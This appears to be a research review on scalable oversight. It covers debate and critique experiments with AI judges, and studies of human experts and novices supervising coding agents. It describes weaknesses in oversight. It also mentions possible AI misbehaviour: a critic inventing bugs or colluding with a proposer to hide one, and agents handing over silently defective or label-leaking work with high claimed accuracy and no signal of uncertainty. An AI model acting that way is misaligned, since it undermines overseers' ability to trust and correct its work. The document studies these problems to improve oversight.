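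The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by accepting everything. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for identifying correct answers and one for identifying incorrect answers. Each score combines the share of those answers that the judge found with how often the judge was right when it gave an answer that label. If 70 of 100 answers are correct and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70%, but it scores 0.82 on correct answers and 0 on incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

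| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone: debater / judge | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points |

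Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the last two. The gain for the first Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge simpler instructions, mainly because the judge then did better under consultancy. They regard the smaller figure as the safer estimate. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same improvement on the code tasks, so the benefit did not come simply from having more text to read.

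Where debate helped, it mostly reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 points. The share of correct answers they rejected stayed about the same. In training, accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake because it rewards the model for flawed work. Claude Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. It tended to reject too many correct answers when it saw only the answer, so the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more of them.

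### An objection the judge can check

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a case that shows how a critique can work. One problem asked for a tree with *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. A tree is a set of points that branch out from a root, and a point's subtree is that point and everything below it. The program declared the task impossible only if *s* was less than *n*.

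That test was too weak. The root's subtree contains all *n* points and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees contains at least one, so the total is at least 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and one trivial case, found no error and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing case. The judge then worked out the minimum for itself, saw that three points need a total of at least 5, traced what the program did when asked for a total of 3, and rejected the program.

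The judge had not found the mistake but could confirm it with a little arithmetic. A person who could not have written the program might manage the same check. Someone who could not follow the arithmetic would have had to decide whether to believe the proposer or the critic.

In another case, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, confidently rejected a correct objection. The critic had pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. Before rejecting the objection, the judge drew up a table that appeared to test this input, but the table relied on a special rule for zero that did not exist in the code.

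### Two conditions that pull in different directions

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairings to two conditions. The critic must be able to tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can from the answer alone, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in all three pairings where debate helped, and both failed in the other two.

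Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at checking answers. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, but this was not enough for debate to help. For the two smallest judges, the critic had no useful advantage. Qwen3-4B classified answers almost exactly as well as its critic, although the critic was much larger and solved more of the problems.

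The judges appear to have behaved differently in the transcripts. The researchers reviewed the transcripts and recorded how often the judge had worked something out for itself. The table gives the rates for correct verdicts.

| Judge | Checked for itself under consultancy | Checked for itself in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
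| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

The two judges that gained nothing checked less when there was a critic. When they saw only the answer and the critic's first message, their checking rates fell further, to 16% for gpt-oss-20B and 25% for Qwen3-4B. The assistance seems to have replaced some of their own checking without giving them anything better.

The critic needs to be better than the judge, which favours weak judges because a given critic has a larger advantage over them. But the judge also needs to check the critic's claims, which favours competent judges. In an invented example, a critic scores 85, a weaker judge scores 60 alone and a stronger judge scores 80 alone. If both judges use everything the critic knows, the weaker one gains 25 points, the stronger one gains 5, and the gap between them disappears. If the weaker judge uses only a tenth of the critic's advantage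 and the stronger judge uses all of it, they score 62.5 and 85, and the gap grows from 20 points to 22.5. With these scores, the weaker judge gains more than the stronger one if it uses more than a fifth of the critic's advantage.

The five pairings do not test the two conditions separately. For the two smallest judges, both conditions failed together, so the lack of any critic advantage might alone explain why they gained nothing, regardless of how little they checked. The checking rates in the table cover only correct verdicts, so they do not settle this either. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis and acknowledge that they cannot fully separate it from general differences in capability. A better test would pair one judge with critics of different quality, then pair one critic with judges that differ in how much they check.

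The results also leave some doubt about how much the judges' checking added. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own score. A judge that always sided with the critic would have matched that score exactly. The transcripts show that these judges worked through the problems, but doing so did not make them much more accurate than the critic.

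Checking the critic matters more if it may be dishonest. In these experiments, the critic chose its own position, and most of its mistakes were accepting wrong answers rather than inventing objections, so a judge could have followed it fairly safely. A judge that only follows the critic has no protection if the critic invents bugs or cooperates with the proposer to hide one.

### Solving, checking and the meaning of weakness

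A judge's ability to solve the problems alone does not predict whether it gains from assistance. Gemini 3 Flash solved 13% of the logic puzzles and gained 14 points, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. A judge can therefore be poor at solving a problem and still be good at using a critique of someone else's solution. The puzzles are harder than the programming problems, so Gemini 3 Flash is not necessarily the weaker model.

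Of the three judges tested on code, only the one that solved the most problems benefited from debate. The sample is small and each judge had a different critic, but the result suggests that debate widened the gap between judges on this task. Elasky and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a capability threshold. The least capable judges checked less often and made more reasoning mistakes when they did.

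A weak judge may be unable to find errors or unable to confirm them. Critiques help judges find errors, but they depend on the judge being reasonably able to confirm them. An overseer who knows little about programming but can trace a short example may gain more from a critique than an expert who would have found the bug anyway, though an overseer who can't trace the example may gain nothing.

### Do more rounds help?

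Nearly all the benefit in the May 2026 experiments came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later exchanges, the scores of the judges that had benefited from the full debate did not change detectably, and 94 to 99% of their verdicts stayed the same. For labelling answers, a single critique therefore worked about as well as a full debate and took less computation. The two judges that had not benefited from a full debate did not benefit from the shorter version either.

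Extra rounds may matter more during training, when debaters learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared debates of one, two and three turns, using the judge's verdicts as the reward. The researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. With the weakened judge, each extra turn kept the verdicts more reliable and led to more accurate answers. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, a third turn didn't help because two had already kept its verdicts reliable.

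Because the same model served as both the weaker and the stronger judge, differences between models can't explain the result, which is direct evidence that extra assistance can help a weaker judge more. But two turns of debate did not make up for the weakened judge's lost reasoning, and it was still much less reliable than the normal judge. The weakened judge also kept its knowledge and its ability to understand an argument, which may be why it could benefit when Qwen3-4B could not.

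Debate can leave a judge much less accurate than consultancy when both sides are wrong. In work published in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had two models each propose a program and defend it. When GPT-5 wrote both programs and both were wrong, the judge gave the right verdict 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% after consultancy. The judge seems to have assumed that one of two confident opponents must be right. A critic that can say the answer is wrong avoids this problem because it doesn't offer an alternative for the judge to accept.

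### How far model judges can stand for people

Researchers use models as judges because they are cheap and because developers already use them to label training data. The results apply directly to that labeling, but they are weaker evidence about people, who seem to respond to assistance differently from models. In the experiment on QuALITY stories, people gained three times as much from consultancy as models did, although both gained equally from debate.

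Judges with similar average accuracy can also reach different verdicts. In the COVID-19 study, people were right on 70.1% of claims after a debate, and GPT-4o as a judge was right on 69.8%. But when the model judged the same debates that people had read, it reached the same verdict only 67.9% of the time, which is only a little above the 58% or so expected if the two had made their mistakes independently. After consultancy, they agreed 52.2% of the time, no better than chance.

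When the researchers asked GPT-4o to play each participant, using that person's background and beliefs, its agreement with people rose to 64.7% after consultancy but did not improve after debate. The role-playing model was also right on 77.3% of claims after debates in which the debaters knew nothing about the judge, well above the accuracy of the people it was meant to represent. A developer who used such a model to predict how well human overseers would perform would expect too much of them.

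Models and people are also weak in different ways. A small model tends to know less, reason less well and follow instructions less reliably, whereas a person may reason well but know nothing about the subject. Such a person might pass the checking condition where a small model fails it. But checking takes people time and effort, and a tired contractor may just summarise a critique even when able to check it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training makes models better at answering questions directly than at judging debates. If so, experiments with model judges would understate how much debate can help people.

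Finding out who benefits therefore requires experiments on people whose ability has been measured. Khan and colleagues' judges lacked a text, and the COVID-19 judges differed in their beliefs, so neither result shows whether critiques help less able people more. Researchers could first measure how well people detect errors alone and how well they confirm errors pointed out to them. They could then randomly assign critiques, some with invented objections, and record who rejects the false objections. If the May 2026 explanation holds for people, those who are poor at finding errors but good at confirming them should gain most.

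## Experts and novices supervising AI agents

Critiques and debates point out possible mistakes to the judge, but people who supervise an AI agent usually have to find mistakes themselves. An agent works through many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing errors, and then hands over finished work. According to *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of logs from real coding sessions, agents rarely signal uncertainty, and users typically catch errors only when they inspect the output. In two experiments from October 2026, people with more relevant skill understood an agent's work better or corrected more of its hidden errors, although many skilled people also missed them. Everyone in both experiments had an agent, so the results cannot show whether the agent widened the gap between more and less skilled people.

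### A model that predicts its own label

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave. The group included five data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers. All used the same agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and said what they were thinking as they worked. The task came from a real hiring test for data scientists, which gave applicants several days but didn't allow them to use AI.

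The data described how employees worked but did not record who had left. Participants were told this in the instructions and asked to deal with it. When the researchers gave the agent only the instructions, it made up a rule for labeling employees as leavers, then trained a model to predict those labels from the same columns the rule used. For example, the rule might be that anyone who works more than ten hours a week outside normal hours will leave.

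| Employee | After-hours work per week | Agent's label | Model's prediction | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 hours | Leaves | Leaves | Stayed |
| B | 12 hours | Leaves | Leaves | Left |
| C | 3 hours | Stays | Stays | Left |
| D | 2 hours | Stays | Stays | Stayed |

The model only has to recover the ten-hour rule. Its predictions match the agent's label for all four employees, so its measured accuracy is 100%, but they match what really happened for only two. Statisticians call this label leakage because the inputs already contain the answer. In the researchers' trials, the measured accuracy of the agent's models was about 90% or more, which looks like success to anyone who doesn't check where the labels came from. A sounder prototype would exclude the columns that define the label from the inputs, or use earlier weeks to predict later ones.

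Participants submitted notebooks, documents that combine code, results and explanation. Eleven of the 20 notebooks contained the leak. Five others could not contain it because they had no trained model, so 11 of the 15 participants who trained a model had the leak.

### Completion and understanding

Ma and colleagues classed 8 participants as experts and 12 as novices based on their self-rated data-science experience. They scored each notebook for completeness (how much of the required work it contained) and validity (whether it handled the missing label, the model and the testing soundly). They also interviewed participants about what their model used and what was wrong with it.

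| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Left the implementation to the agent | 3 of 8 | 10 of 12 |
| Ran the whole analysis and showed example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Trained a model with the leak | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| Could explain which features the model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |

Novices' notebooks were 14.6% more complete on average, but novices understood much less of what they handed in. Two designers produced fully complete notebooks and scored zero on understanding. Across the group, the seven people with the best understanding had notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven. Anyone judging these professionals by how finished their work looked would have favored many of those who understood it least.

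Experts were only slightly better than novices at avoiding the trap, and would have done worse if one more of them had fallen into it. Only two people, both expert data scientists, showed in the interview that they had noticed the leak or deliberately avoided it. One novice checked the work by having agents criticise one another's output, and another asked the agent whether the prototype met all the requirements, but neither discovered the problem. A designer who read through the agent's output said she "cannot really pick out issues, but I will keep reading".

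People who kept more of the decisions for themselves understood more (correlation 0.73) but finished less (−0.59). Experts may therefore have understood more partly because they took a larger part in the work, and not only because they knew more to begin with. Expertise did not help those who stayed out of the work. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding, including one who handed the job to three further agents, did not look at their intermediate steps and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

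Novices also overestimated how involved they would be. Before the session, participants rated on a five-point scale how much human involvement AI agents need in their job, and the researchers later rated each session on the same scale. Seven of the 12 novices claimed more involvement than they showed, and none claimed less. On average, the experts' claims were close to their behaviour. However, the question was about their usual work, and a designer may supervise an agent more closely on design tasks.

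These differences come from only 20 people, so they are suggestive at best. The expertise score is an imperfect measure of data-science skill because seven of its 28 questions asked how often people used AI for data-science work. The experts may therefore also have been more practised at using AI.

### Checking without AI help

After the main task, the same people spent 30 minutes checking work without AI help, first improving a plan and then criticising a notebook. They were told an AI agent had produced both. The work concerned how many employees had adopted an AI tool and whether those who used it collaborated differently. Ma and colleagues had planted eight flaws in it.

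Fourteen of the 20 participants noticed that the analysis dropped everyone who had never used the tool, which made it impossible to calculate what share of employees had adopted it. Twelve noticed that it measured adoption in only one way, and 12 noticed that it compared departments but not levels of seniority. Eight noticed an unsuitable chart, and five noticed an arbitrary threshold for treating a correlation as meaningful. People could find all five flaws by reading the text.

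Almost nobody found the other three flaws, which required comparing a statement with the code or the results. Three people noticed that a chart's scale made tiny differences look large. Nobody noticed that the code did not do what the text described, or that the text never stated the main result, which was that the correlations were about −0.005, meaning no relationship. The text explained only what a high or a negative correlation would have meant.

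So these professionals missed errors of this kind even without an agent to rely on, and the leak in the main task was hard to see for the same reason. The researchers do not report results separately for experts and novices. No one checked the same plan and notebook with AI help, so the exercise cannot show what that help would have added.

### Silent and visible defects

In the other October experiment, the researchers controlled which errors the agent made. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, visibly broken on another and silently defective on the third. The visibly broken code failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem, while the silently defective code passed.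 Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, edit it, run their own tests or question the agent.

One task was to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds. The defective code ignored refunds, so if a member had paid $50 and received $50 back, it gave a total of $50 instead of zero. A participant would see the error by testing that case, but not by testing a cancelled charge, which the code handled correctly.

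Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). They had to make the visibly broken code pass its checks before they could move on, so only the silent defects tested whether people would look for a problem without being told to. Participants resolved 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of those in a task about overlapping class times, so the overall rates depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

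People who rated themselves better at Python resolved more silent defects.

| Self-rated Python proficiency | People | Silent defects resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The trend was statistically significant (p = 0.041), but the beginners' figure amounts to only about two resolved defects. People who often delegated long tasks to AI were not detectably more thorough or successful than those who seldom did. Familiarity with agents therefore seems a poor basis for choosing overseers, although a sample of 36 could be too small to reveal a modest benefit.

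### Where the checking failed

Participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks. But in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they never produced evidence that could have revealed it. Many reran the example supplied with the task, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In five of the other nine tasks, they produced the decisive evidence but did not recognise what it meant, and in the remaining four they recognised the defect but did not fix it.

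Dissanayake and colleagues do not report these stages separately for beginners and advanced programmers. Separate results would help in choosing assistance, because an overseer who cannot think of the right test may need only a suggestion, such as "try a full refund", while one who misreads the result needs an explanation or more training.

People were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they resolved one. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for missed ones. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. In the data-science study, professionals who trusted AI more were also more confident in their notebooks (correlation 0.68), but their notebooks were no more valid or complete. An employer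 who rechecked only the work that overseers felt unsure about would therefore miss most of the defects.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only for comparing tasks done by the same person. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. They may have felt thorough partly because they had found something. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have been spent on the repair.

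A visible failure may make people more careful for a while. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Drivers similarly become less attentive over time under partial automation. However, the one-in-11 result comes from only six people, and the tasks were not equally hard. Overall, participants resolved about 40% of silent defects, whether the defects came before or after a visible failure.

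### What a comparison group adds

Neither October experiment had an unassisted group, so neither can show how the agent changed the gap between strong and weak overseers. With the agent, beginners corrected about 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers about 57%, a difference of 40 points. The experiment is compatible with either of two invented baselines. If beginners writing the code alone would have got it right in 10% of these tasks and advanced programmers in 80%, the agent narrowed the gap but made the advanced programmers do worse. If the figures were 20% and 40%, the agent widened the gap.

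*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. The researchers first tested 54 computer science students on web programming, then asked them to build a variant of tic-tac-toe. They randomly assigned some students an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. Afterwards, all the students answered questions about their own code and extended it with only the chatbot to help.

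Among students who used the chatbot, those who scored higher on the first test built more accurate games. With the agent, everyone's game was highly accurate, and first-test scores made no detectable difference. The agent improved the weaker students' finished games, as we would expect when people can defer to an assistant that is good at the task.

However, students with the agent answered far fewer comprehension questions correctly than those with the chatbot, a difference of more than 0.8 standard deviations. In both groups, more skilled students understood more. The agent therefore seems to have lowered understanding at every skill level without closing the gap between stronger and weaker students. Even students who accepted its changes one file at a time scored below the chatbot group's average. When students had to extend their code without the agent, those who had used it did little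 better than the others, although they started from more accurate games.

The comparison has two limits. First, the chatbot was also a form of AI help, so the experiment did not measure unaided performance. Second, half of the questions tested whether students could recognise what was in their code without looking at it, and people naturally remember code they have written. An overseer can look at the code, so students who scored poorly on these questions may still be able to find errors in it.

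### Time limits

Whether AI evens out differences in skill may depend on how much time people have. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2025) studied 36 graduate students in a data-science course for product managers, some with technical backgrounds and others from fields such as music or journalism. In one class, the students had about 15 minutes for each of four tasks and could use Google's Gemini assistant for two of them. When students worked without Gemini, those with more technical experience did significantly better (p = 0.027), but the difference was not significant when they had it.

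The students then did four homework assignments, two weeks apart, all with the assistant available. With ample time, technical experience again predicted better grades. Each extra unit on the experience scale was associated with about 6 more points (p = 0.041), and a typical grade was about 90. Experience with language models did not predict grades, consistent with the finding that practice with agents did not help people catch silent defects.

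One plausible explanation is that under time pressure, everyone hands in something close to the assistant's first attempt, so skill makes little difference. With more time, people who know the subject can find the attempt's faults and improve on it. The 30-minute limit in the October study may also have disadvantaged the experts, who spent time exploring the data and checking the agent's decisions. They might have finished too if they had been given several days, as in the original hiring test.

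But the homework had no group without AI. Experienced students might have had an even larger advantage without the assistant, which would mean that it narrowed the gap there too. The assignments also used different data and followed a 90-minute demonstration of how to use the assistant, so time was not the only change. The loss of statistical significance in the class exercise does not prove that the gap disappeared, especially with so few students. The results show that experience still matters when people have AI and plenty of time, but they do not show that having more time makes AI help experts more than novices.

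### Does working with AI build the skill to check it?

A novice who supervises an agent could become a better overseer through practice. But relying on AI may keep novices from ever acquiring the skill, just as it may cause experienced doctors to lose theirs. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles to test how AI help affects learning. In each puzzle, people had to work out the order of six objects from five clues. The 124 participants solved puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with or without the option of AI help, then alone again.

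Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object. People earned one point for each puzzle they solved and lost points for each request, 0.1 in the low-penalty group and 0.18 in the high-penalty group. The researchers measured how many objects people placed correctly per minute before and after the middle phase.

| Help during the middle phase | Participants | Improvement in correct objects per minute |
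|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 1.95 |
| Costly | 39 | 1.66 |
| Cheap | 43 | 1.32 |

The averages suggest that easy access to help slowed learning, but the statistical evidence is weak. The comparison between no help and cheap help gave p < 0.10 on a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.2. Based on the reported figures, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of cheap help runs roughly from 1.6 fewer objects per minute to 0.3 more. In the final phase, the groups placed the same number of objects correctly, but the cheap-help group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the no-help group.

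Participants who spent more of the middle phase working independently improved more, but the number of requests they made for help did not predict improvement. Those who started with less ability also improved more, perhaps because they had more room to improve. Participants chose how long to try before asking, so the more motivated ones may have both tried longer and learned more. Because the AI was always right, the experiment provides some evidence about learning to solve puzzles but no direct evidence about learning to catch an assistant's mistakes.

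*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) provides stronger evidence on skills needed to oversee code. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's main ideas. Anthropic's summary of the research reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, and the AI group did not finish significantly faster.

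How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted them into six patterns of use. In the three patterns where people kept thinking for themselves, for example by asking for explanations or asking only about concepts, average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, which included leaving all the coding to the AI, averages ranged from 24% to 39%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so more able or more curious people may have chosen the patterns with higher scores. Most participants had at least seven years' programming experience and were novices only with this library. A complete beginner might find it harder to ask useful questions.

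People may also learn to check better by finding out what they missed. Between the two rounds of the silent-defect experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had performed. Participants did extra checking in about 92% of first-round tasks and 91% of second-round tasks, but the share of tasks in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. This improvement remained after the researchers accounted for differences between tasks. Everyone saw their results, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.
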